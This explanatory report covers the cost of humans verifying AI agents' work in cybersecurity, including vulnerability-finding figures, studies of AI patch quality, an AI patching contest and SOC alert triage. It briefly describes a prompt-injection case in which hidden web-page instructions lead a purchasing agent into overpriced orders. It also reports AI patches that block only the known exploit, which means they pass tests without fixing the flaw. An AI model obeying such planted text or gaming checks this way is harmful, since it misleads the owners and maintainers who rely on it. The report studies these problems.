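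In their theory, every task has two costs. The cost to automate is the cost of having an agent do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out how good the result is, divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a bad investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict a result without waiting for it.

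An agent is economical when the cost to automate is below the human wage. A check is affordable when the cost to verify is below the verification budget, the most that anyone is willing to pay for safety on that task. In the simpler cost model above, the equivalent budget is pqH − D, the expected harm the check prevents minus the cost of waiting. This is $800 for the payment system when the agent is wrong 1% of the time. A company's budget shrinks if most of the harm falls on other people, so Catalini and colleagues want law and insurance to make companies bear it.

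The two comparisons divide work into four zones. The last column describes a hypothetical economy in which agents can economically do 80% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%.

| Zone | Agent cheaper than a person? | Check affordable? | Share of tasks in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | 35% |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | 45% |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | 15% |
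| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | 5% |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do economically minus the share that people can afford to verify. Here it is 30 percentage points, smaller than the 45% in the Runaway Risk Zone, because people can afford to verify some tasks that agents cannot yet do economically. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference but use the gap as a rough gauge of risk because they expect that agents will eventually be able to do nearly everything.

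Their concern is the Runaway Risk Zone, where companies have a reason to use agents because the work is cheap and any harm comes later, often to somebody else. One of their examples is a program that passes all its tests but depends on a component with a hidden vulnerability. Catalini told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that such unverified work is "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes".

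They also expect people to become worse at verifying, because agents are taking over the routine tasks that give workers experience. In the simplified model, experience settles at a level proportional to time spent practicing, so halving practice eventually halves experience and doubles the cost to verify. Murray mentions research in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs fell by around 16%. That fits the prediction, but a fall in employment does not by itself show that the next generation of experts will be less able to check an agent's work.

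#### What the theory proves and what it assumes

Catalini and colleagues prove four propositions, each of which follows quickly from its assumptions. First, as computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks that agents can do economically approaches 100%, but the share that people can verify does not grow with it, because the formula for the cost of verification does not include computing power. Second, if automation reduces practice and nothing replaces it, people lose experience and can verify fewer tasks. Third, alignment, meaning how closely agents follow human intentions, settles at a lower level when the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify is wider, or when people spend less time on oversight. Fourth, bigger verification budgets, more practice and faster feedback all increase the share of tasks that people can verify.

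Catalini and colleagues assume the formulas for the two costs, and their core model takes the wage, the verification budget and the path of computing power as given. They also assume that automation reduces human practice and that using AI to check AI makes agents drift faster from what people want, because the checker and the agent share blind spots. They estimate none of these relationships from data. Their propositions therefore show what would happen if verification depended on scarce human experience, but not how much it actually depends on it.

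Their claim that economic value "remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth" goes further than their equations. In their production function, verified agent labour is the verifiable share multiplied by total agent labour, which grows with computing power. If the verifiable share stayed at 35%, a hundred times as many agents would still do a hundred times as much verified work. Scarce human oversight would reduce the benefit of each extra agent but never bring it to zero. To produce a strict cap, the model would need to include the hours of checking that each extra piece of work requires, as the 1/s ceiling does.

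#### Objections

The most obvious objection is that verification may become easier too. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly argues that verification limits how companies use agents, but adds that if checking is hard only because nobody has built the tools for it, the limit should weaken as evaluation tools improve. The effort of checking also depends partly on how the output is presented. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort. It recommends showing reviewers evidence that makes each claim easy to challenge, but warns that nearly all the research on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

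In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so people don't have to. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics research into Lean, found that this takes real effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues more generally that automatic checks reduce the human effort on each task, but someone still has to decide what a new piece of work should achieve. In cybersecurity, for example, a patch can pass every test without doing what the owner needed.

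Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as mathematical proofs and predicted protein shapes, is easy to verify, and they list better monitoring and tamper-evident records as ways to reduce the cost of verification. However, they count a check that becomes measurable, like an automated test, as ordinary execution rather than verification. This makes their central claim hard to refute, because if every check that becomes cheap is reclassified, only the expensive ones will still count as verification. A fairer test is whether people spend less total time on checking per unit of useful work.

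Another objection is that the theory treats unverified output as adding nothing to productive capacity, even if the agents are perfectly aligned. In the simpler cost model, an agent that quarantines emails correctly 99% of the time is useful without any checks, and checking every email would cost ten times as much as the mistakes. The theory's core equations contain no error rate, so they give the same result for an unverified agent that is nearly always right and one that is often wrong. Settling whether checking really is the main limit in cybersecurity therefore requires evidence from security work.

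### Errors that spread

One mistake can also cause others. If an agent wrongly records an attacker's internet address as safe, it may then close every alert that mentions that address. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing hidden instructions to ignore a rival, then places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would probably have placed one bad order.

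They model this by letting a stand for the share of actions that nobody reviews. If h is the expected harm of one unreviewed action and β is the strength of the spread, the expected cost per action is:

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of the reviews. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than a because mistakes feed into other unreviewed actions. Reviews in this model catch every mistake and cause no delay. Without spread, β is zero and the best policy is all or nothing: review everything if h is greater than c, and otherwise review nothing. With spread, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is:

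a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The formula holds when its result lies between 0 and 1. Darapaneni and colleagues set β at 1.5. For an agent whose expected harm is a third of the review cost, they report an a* of 0.78, but the formula gives 0.67. A value of 0.78 would require an expected harm of 0.3 times the review cost. For an agent whose expected harm is 0.8 times the review cost, the formula gives 0.08, as they report. If the expected harm equals or exceeds the review cost, people should review everything.

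They add that full autonomy is not worthwhile even when the harm, h, is below the review cost, c, but this is true only when h is above a certain level. With β at 1.5, leaving everything unreviewed costs least whenever h is a quarter of c or less.

Getting a* exactly right saves little in the following examples, but ignoring spread can double the cost. With a $50 review and $40 of expected harm, the ideal policy of reviewing 92% of actions costs $49.58 per action. Reviewing all of them costs $50, and reviewing none costs $100. Under the model without spread, reviewing none would look best, because $40 is less than $50. With about $17 of expected harm, the ideal policy costs about $39, compared with about $42 for no review and $50 for full review.

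Nobody has measured h or β for a working agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. Spread also depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. A daily review would have stopped the purchasing agent long before its fortieth order, so people can sometimes reduce β with less effort than it would take to review more actions.

Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest a limit on total spending, based on a 2002 result by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Under certain assumptions, the best investment in information security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. The limit does not apply to a check with a fixed price, because Gordon and Loeb considered protection that a company can buy in small amounts, with each extra dollar adding less protection. If the payment-system agent errs once in 1,000 actions, the expected loss is $100 per action. A $50 check is then worth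 buying because it removes $80 of that loss, even though its price is half the expected loss.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

An average error rate can hide large differences between actions. Suppose a mistake costs $5,000 and a $50 check catches 80% of mistakes, so a check is worth its cost only when the error rate is above 1.25%. Suppose also that nine in ten of an agent's actions are routine, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the rest are unusual, with an error rate of 9.1%. The overall error rate is 1%, which is below the threshold, but the rate for unusual actions is well above it. The average cost per action, including mistakes, is $50 with no checks, $60 if every action is checked, and $18.60 if only the unusual ones are.

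The difficulty is recognising an unusual action before knowing whether it is wrong. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes using an organisation's past records to do this. Its rule sends a decision to a person if the records contain too few similar cases, the money at stake is high, or past cases led to many different next steps. The paper measures that variety with entropy, where two equally likely next steps give one bit and four give two.

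The rule was applied to a multinational company's purchasing records, which covered 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. With a limit of 2 bits of entropy, 72.2% of steps could run without review, but only 49.6% of cases could run without review from start to finish, because a case needs a person if even one of its steps does. At a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%.

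The large drop in whole cases came from a few common steps, such as creating an order or recording an invoice. In the later part of the records, the 33 situations that fell between the two limits made up only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. A company that wants fewer interruptions might gain more by making those steps more predictable than by improving the agent everywhere.

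Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated a simple agent that always chose the most common next step from earlier records. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits reduced the average number of human interventions per case from 3.02 to 2.26, but the share of cases completed without an unreviewed mistake also fell, from 55.6% to 49.6%. Whether that is a good trade depends on H and c, since their cost equation assigns a cost to each human decision and each unreviewed error.

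The simulated agent is far cruder than a modern AI agent, and its choices were marked wrong whenever they differed from what the company's staff had done, even if equally good. Its accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about current agents. The gap between accuracy on single steps and on whole cases applies more generally, because it comes from the structure of the work.

Attackers try to make their activity look routine, a problem that purchasing records mostly lack. An attacker might log in with a stolen password during office hours, for example, and a rule that sends only unusual cases to a person would tend to miss the attack. A SOC that uses selective review therefore also needs to review some routine cases at random, to catch these attacks and to check whether the error rate on routine work is as low as it assumes.

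## Human review of vulnerabilities and patches produced by AI

Some of the best public figures on human review come from the search for software flaws, because Anthropic publishes how many of its models' findings remain after each stage. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source projects, and six outside security firms check the results. The figures allow rough estimates of the error rate and the cost of a check, but they come from a company that sells the models.

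### From candidate to patch

Anthropic (2026) lists its totals up to 2 November on a public dashboard. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude reported, before anyone checked it.

| Stage | Findings | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by the firm | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
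| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported directly, without independent review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Only 1.7% of the candidates had led to a known patch. About three-quarters had reached neither an outside firm nor a maintainer.

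Anthropic had sent maintainers fewer than a third of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed as valid. Dividing the total of 5,087 reports by 6,009 gives a misleading 85%, because most of those reports never went through a firm. Some of the 4,147 unreported findings will never be sent, because "valid" includes flaws that somebody else had already reported. But Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

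By late May 2026, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports, of which 97 had led to patches. Over the next five months or so, the share of reports with a patch doubled from 6.1% to 12.4%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every new patch.

Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were recent, and developers by convention get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by late May, about 60% of those early reports would still have lacked a known fix in November.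 The true figure is probably higher because some of the patches must fix flaws reported later, though Anthropic has also removed duplicates from its totals.

### Why people review findings that are usually valid

The outside firms reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real and judge how serious it is. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainer. Because 94% of findings are valid, removing the false ones is a small part of what this work achieves. A firm has to review about 17 findings to remove one false one. In the cost model, removing false findings would be enough to justify a review only if a false report did at least 17 times as much harm as the review costs. It would not be enough if a maintainer could reject a false report in the time a firm takes to review one.

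Mythos Preview's error rate is much higher if overrating a flaw's severity counts as an error. By late May, people had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, the top two of four grades. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and that serious. The error rate is thus 9.4% for whether a flaw exists and 37.6% for whether it deserves urgent attention. At the higher rate, a review that catches nearly every error is worthwhile when an error costs more than about 2.7 times as much as the review. Overrating may lead a maintainer with a long queue to spend the week on a minor flaw while a dangerous one waits.

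Maintainers' own ratings are lower still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity suspected that Claude had used a generic prompt and that a prompt written by a specialist in rating severity would produce more accurate ratings.

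Review is also needed to catch duplicates, which count as valid but give the maintainer more to read without adding information. Review has missed some of them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three totals fell in November because the company discovered that many findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

Maintainers' goodwill matters too, because they have been receiving many poor AI-written reports. A maintainer who has wasted several evenings on invented flaws may stop reading reports from that sender, including the true ones. This risk is a reason to check reports more carefully than the time lost on a single mistake would justify.

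### Reports that skip independent review

About 63% of Anthropic's reports went directly to maintainers, without review by an outside firm. In May, Anthropic said it sometimes did this at maintainers' request. In November, it said it also sent findings directly without such a request, and warned that direct reports may contain false positives.

A maintainer cannot responsibly fix a flaw without first establishing that it exists, so direct reporting mostly moves the checking to maintainers instead of removing it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that has many billions of installations. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability takes "hours to days per issue". Once the team confirms a flaw, the fix is usually quick.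 If each of the 3,225 direct reports took four hours to assess, the total would be 12,900 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

Outside review would save maintainers some of that time by removing false reports and giving them a more reliable order in which to read the rest, though they would still have to assess the reports that firms have checked. But review takes time, and other people may find the same flaw meanwhile. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone who knows the code may also spot a false report faster than an outsider. Direct reporting is therefore reasonable for maintainers who ask for it. For others, it shifts the work of checking from Anthropic to maintainers, who are often unpaid volunteers.

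#### How better reports changed the work at curl

curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. As chatbots spread, it attracted reports that sounded expert and were false. One that Stenberg shows described a function that did not exist, a debugging session that never took place and a crash that did not happen. On 1 February 2026 the project ended the bounty, after what Stenberg calls the burnout of saying "this isn't real" many times a day.

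Later reports were much better. Stenberg describes them as high in quality but still numerous, and finds AI very good at spotting bugs but still weak at understanding security context. Many reports describe a real bug that is not a vulnerability because no attacker could exploit it. Several people also run the same tools on curl and report the same bug.

In Stenberg's experience, better reports take longer to assess. If a report cites a function that does not exist, someone who knows curl can look for it and close the report. When a report is technically correct, the team has to work out who could trigger the fault and what they would gain. Each check at curl therefore took longer as AI made fewer obvious mistakes.

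Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells software-security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers assess them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, excluding fixes. Each finding therefore cost about nine cents to generate and would cost $36 to assess. The application's owner could spend less by checking only the 1,000 or so findings that the scan rated as high-severity, but would then rely on a kind of rating that maintainers have found unreliable.

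### Companies that patch their own code

Companies patch vulnerabilities faster in their own software. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's own code, had used the model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks since launch. That is over three times as many patches as the open-source programme had recorded by November. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

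Anthropic's explanation is that companies fix code they own, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on confidential coordination between finder and maintainer. The example of Firefox supports this, because its code is open source but Mozilla pays engineers to maintain it. A company that pays to review its own code also suffers if a flaw stays unfixed. Its developers know what the code should do and can test a fix without waiting for an outside maintainer to reply.

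The 2,100 patches are weaker evidence that companies need less review. Anthropic did not say how many customers made them, how serious the flaws were or how many of the patches worked. Companies may have used their existing staff to review each patch carefully. If so, they needed just as much review but had more money for it.

One way to help volunteers is to lend them such staff. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a programme run with OpenAI in which Trail of Bits engineers sort the AI's findings and then work on fixes with the maintainers. The first week covered 19 projects, including curl. The programme gives maintainers a proposed fix and someone to ask about it, but they still have to decide whether the patch belongs in their project.

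### Disputes over Anthropic's figures

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) was unconvinced by the May report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but thought it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

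The low number of patches may simply reflect overloaded maintainers, an explanation that Stenberg's account makes credible. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic keeps details private until the disclosure period ends, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Meanwhile, it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases a finding, anyone can check it against the earlier hash. A match proves that the company did not rewrite the finding afterwards, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

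Garrity examined these public records in late summer and questioned the 91.4% validity rate that Anthropic then claimed. The list contained 202 fixed findings and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The number of fixes also didn't match the dashboard, which showed 421 patches. Garrity compared this with the results at curl, where three of five findings from Mythos Preview were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

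Anthropic's published definitions address part of this. The company withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if the flaw was already known, or if an edit to the text produced a new hash, so a withdrawn finding may still be real. However, the definitions do not explain the gap between 202 and 421, and the duplicates that Anthropic removed in November suggest that Garrity was right to doubt how carefully it had checked its records.

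The five curl findings are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands of reviews. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the curl result but notes that Firefox and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported the opposite pattern. curl is also among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so the easy flaws had probably already been fixed. The share of valid findings may vary widely between projects, so a maintainer deciding how much to check should give more weight to their own project's record than to the 94% average.

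### How often AI patches are correct

A bad patch can break a working program or leave its owner falsely reassured, whereas a report of a flaw changes nothing until someone acts on it. The most widely reported test of AI patches is *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026), from the password manager company 1Password. It gave two models six serious flaws to patch in well-known software, including Linux and Chrome. The official fix for each flaw involved several files, functions or paths through the code. All six flaws had become public between late March and mid-May 2026. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet said the team wanted recent flaws so that the models could not simply remember the published fix.

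The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded. Each made 540 attempts per flaw, or 6,480 in all. The researchers combined nine sets of instructions with three ways of working, and repeated each combination 20 times. Depending on the way of working, the model had one try, could improve its patch using an automatic test, or could explore freely. Some instructions were deliberately wrong about the cause or the fix, since developers also make such mistakes. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

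1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), with results revised in October, found that only 26.0% of patches fixed the flaw without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something they should not have, for instance by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or did both. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that patches that added a new flaw made up only about 4.5% of the total, so most of this group were incomplete repairs. An incomplete repair is less harmful than a new flaw, unless the owner believes the problem is fixed and stops looking.

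More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were still fragile, because they blocked the attacker's route to a dangerous feature but left the feature in place. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The models often tried to neutralise particular characters in the text, but a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one.

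#### The reply from Trail of Bits

In September, Naik of Trail of Bits published a rebuttal that called 1Password's benchmark misleading. According to *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, the main objections were that some instructions told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to run tests, and that the models used their default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Naik also found that 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw, but acknowledged that this figure far overstates how many repaired the flaw correctly.

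The wrong instructions explain only some of the failures. The models' success rate fell to 15% with wrong guidance and rose to 31% with only accurate guidance, but even then about seven in ten patches were defective. The ban on testing and the modest settings could account for more of the failures, since an agent that cannot run its patch has no way to notice that it doesn't work. 1Password has since conceded that the constraints it chose may have limited what the tools could produce.

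1Password's grading of the patches is another weak point. Two AI models, including the one that had written the patch, scored each patch, and the researchers averaged the scores and picked out disagreements for people to examine. This process would not have caught cases where both models passed a faulty patch or failed a sound one.

*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) listed arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier research in the 1Password paper. Hussain and all three 1Password authors once worked at Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits also had a commercial reason to respond, because the paper used two patches from Patch the Planet as examples of the limits of AI repair.

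In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, Davi Ottenheimer raised the more basic objection that the paper gives no comparable success rate for people. In the two codebases where Ottenheimer could check, the first human fix was also defective. One introduced a small counting error into Linux, and the other let a user crash freenginx, a web server. Two cases that were not chosen at random cannot establish a human error rate. But the objection matters for supervision, because a 26% success rate on very difficult repairs would look better if experienced developers managed only 40% at the first attempt.

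### What a blocked exploit proves

The gap between 26% and 86% comes largely from measuring different things. An exploit reaches a flaw by only one route. If the exploit no longer works after a patch, the patch may have removed the flaw, closed only that route, or disabled the feature that contained the flaw. A correct patch has to block every route and keep the program working.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI patching systems on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs and graded the same patches in progressively stricter ways. The three best systems blocked the original exploit in more than 97% of cases. When the researchers tried other inputs that reached the same flaw, 75% to 82% of the patches held. When they also checked that the program still behaved correctly on harmless inputs, only about half passed. The best system solved 59% of the tasks, according to Wheeler,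 and all 11 failed on the same 67.

A patch can pass the first test and still be wrong, as happened with a bug in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. mruby translates a program into simple instructions and then runs them. If a command has 15 or more arguments (the values it works on), the translator should pack them into a list, but because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes left exactly 15 unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the instructions then treated a single value as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

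The developers corrected the number in the translator. The AI agent instead added a check, at the point where the program crashed, that the value was a list. This stopped the known exploit, but similar commands elsewhere could still cause the crash. If the first value was a list, the program passed the new check and continued with the wrong data without any warning, an error that is harder for a person to notice than a crash.

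Agents often take the shortcut of changing code that appears in the crash report. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked on an older set of flaws, 81% of its patches did this, as did 64% even when the developers' fix was elsewhere. Shen and colleagues built their own test from these harder flaws, where the fix lies outside the code in the crash report, and 1Password also chose complex flaws, so neither group's results are a fair estimate for routine bugs. Wheeler notes that AI can be especially good at repairs confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines.

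### The cost of checking a patch

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviewing a complex patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. The reviewer has to know how the flaw arises, which other routes lead to it and what the surrounding code should do, and learning all that is most of the work of fixing the flaw.

Suppose a developer needs ten hours to fix a complex flaw, eight to understand it and two to write and test the patch. With an AI patch, the developer still spends eight hours understanding the flaw and, say, one checking the patch. If the patch is wrong, writing and testing a new one takes another two. At a success rate of 26%, the average is about 10.5 hours, which is longer than working without the AI. The two approaches take the same time when half the AI's patches are correct. Even if all of them were correct, the developer would save only one hour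 in ten, as long as the checking continued. For a simple flaw that takes ten minutes to understand and an hour to fix, a patch that is usually right saves most of the work.

The price of the AI includes little of this cost. In 1Password's study, an attempt and its automatic test cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. The company notes that neither figure includes the work of confirming that the patch fully closes the flaw and preserves the program's behaviour. Cheap attempts can add to that work if they give a reviewer several plausible patches to compare. The saving would be larger if agents also supplied evidence that shortened the eight hours spent understanding the flaw, such as a tested explanation of its cause.

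### A contest without human help

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, AI systems found and patched software flaws for almost six days with no human intervention allowed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition. Its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. They patched 43, or 80% of the flaws found and 68% of those planted. The announcement describes the 68% in one place as a share of the flaws found, but according to its correction, the figure refers to all 63. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

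DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether it is a patch, an exploit or an assessment of someone else's bug report. The seven teams spent about $359,000 on computing and AI models, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. The cost per flaw is much higher than the cost per task partly because several teams repaired the same flaws. Neither average includes the cost of building the systems or the contest.

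#### Why the organisers could check the results

The contest relied on human judgement, much of which people supplied in advance in a form that computers could apply. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the competition, explains that the organisers had written the flaws themselves, so they knew what a perfect search would find and could count what the systems missed. A company scanning its own software has no complete list of flaws to check the results against.

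To prove a flaw, a system usually submitted an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The organisers' software ran the input to check the result, so nobody had to judge whether a written report was true. The same check would have quickly shown that the crash Stenberg's team had to investigate was invented. The organisers tested each patch against the exploits that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only one particular input was less likely to pass. Patches also had to preserve the program's intended behaviour.

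The competition also penalized mistakes. A team whose submissions were 90% accurate lost almost none of its score on a challenge, while a team at 40% lost 13%. Theori, a company, earned more points than Trail of Bits before penalties but finished third behind it because it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. People who send maintainers unverified findings usually face no comparable penalty. Wrong patches also harmed nobody, since the systems worked on copies in isolated networks. In the cost model, the harm from a mistake was close to zero, so human approval of each patch would have brought little benefit.

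Running without people also had a drawback. The systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori, both among the top three, stopped working partway through, and the rules prevented anyone from restarting them. Another team's system produced more than 1,200 exploits for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Much of the winner's lead came from continuing to run while its closest rivals were down. An engineer who only checked that the systems were running, without reviewing patches, could have changed the result.

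#### What the automatic checks missed

Zhang and colleagues later gave the 63 flaws to two simpler patching agents for comparison. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and together they cost $341 in model fees. Two people then independently read the patches that had passed the automatic tests, which took two person-weeks. At $100 an hour, the reading would have cost about $8,000, more than 20 times the model fees.

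Human review also found mistakes that automatic checks had missed. Shen and colleagues cite research on Anthropic's Claude Code and the system of Team Atlanta, the contest's winner, in which 16% to 38% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still incorrect. Automatic checks do leave people with fewer obviously broken patches to read, because agents can use the results to try again. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes comparing newer agents on vulnerabilities from the contest. If a patch fails to compile, breaks an existing test or doesn't stop the crash, the agent gets the error message and up to three attempts in all.

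The contest's method works best for flaws that produce a visible failure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. For example, a website may show one customer another customer's invoices without crashing or displaying an error message. Before a computer can test for that mistake, someone has to specify who may see which invoices.

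## Investigating alerts and responding during an attack

Mistakes are harder to detect in a SOC than in patching, because for most of the alerts it closes, nobody ever finds out whether the verdict was right. A SOC can do harm by acting against an uncompromised system or by acting too late against an attacker.

### From alert to recovery

In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the attack from the centre's records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* At 3:42 a.m. the attacker entered a database through a username that had no password. The break-in raised no alert, and the first came at 3:44, when the attacker used the server to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. By 7:11 the monitoring software had raised 1,100 alerts about the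 server.

An analyst then recognised the attack and cut the server off, about an hour before anyone confirmed that a file the attacker had downloaded was malicious. That evening the SOC blocked outside access to the same kind of database on some other servers. In late December, staff copied the server for a full investigation and shut it down. One containment step happened without a human decision. When the attacker scanned other machines inside the centre, an automatic system blocked the attacker's address.

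| Step | What happens | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Activity matches a detection rule | Software, using rules that people wrote |
| Evidence | Someone searches logs and looks up addresses, devices and users | An analyst or an agent, without approval |
| Verdict | The alert is closed or passed on | An analyst, often a junior one |
| Containment | The SOC blocks an address, disables an account or isolates a machine | An analyst, or the system's manager if the step would interrupt business |
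| Recovery | Staff remove the attacker's access and restore systems | The incident lead and the system's manager |

Antipov (2026) warns in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that an AI agent investigating alerts may correctly dismiss one while related events still need attention. Recovery takes far longer than containment. Yang and colleagues found that the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average for 28 attacks with usable dates.

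### Why an accurate agent can raise mostly false alarms

Real attacks make up a tiny share of what a SOC examines. The Next Web's *Why 2026 will be the year of governed cybersecurity AI* (2026) cites a report by Nextgen Software, a security vendor, in which nearly 30 million leads in 2025 produced about 93,000 confirmed threats, a base rate of 0.31%. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 leads and correctly classifies 99% of the real threats and 99% of the harmless leads.

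| | Real threats | Harmless leads |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says "real" | 307 | 997 |
| Agent says "harmless" | 3 | 98,693 |

If the agent contained every threat it judged real, about three in four containments would affect uncompromised systems. For nine in ten containments to be correct, it could mistake only about 34 of the harmless leads for real threats, an error rate of 0.03%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since an agent that dismissed every lead would be right 99.69% of the time.

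The Illinois data, which come from researchers with no product to sell, show a much lower base rate. Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, only 1,114 came from successful attacks, or about 8 in every 100,000. At that rate, the same agent would raise about 130 false alarms for each true one.

However, the two base rates measure different things. A lead may combine many alerts, and the database attack alone produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The answer also depends on what counts as a threat. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks, such as scans and password guessing. If the agent's job were to block those attackers too, only about 3% of its blocks would be wrong.

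Many of the remaining alerts have an innocent explanation that the alert does not contain. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed SOC staff and found that most supposed false positives were true alarms with a legitimate cause. In Illinois, at least 49% of alerts were of this kind, with causes including scheduled scans, authorised penetration tests and old systems that the SOC had decided to tolerate. An agent needs that local knowledge to dismiss such alerts correctly, and some of it was not written down.

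### How agents perform on test alerts

Tests often use a far higher proportion of real attacks than a SOC would see. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models 100 alerts, half of them real. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, recognised all 50 real alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones, for an accuracy of 96%. If only 0.31% of alerts were real, the same error rates would produce about 26 false alarms for each real threat.

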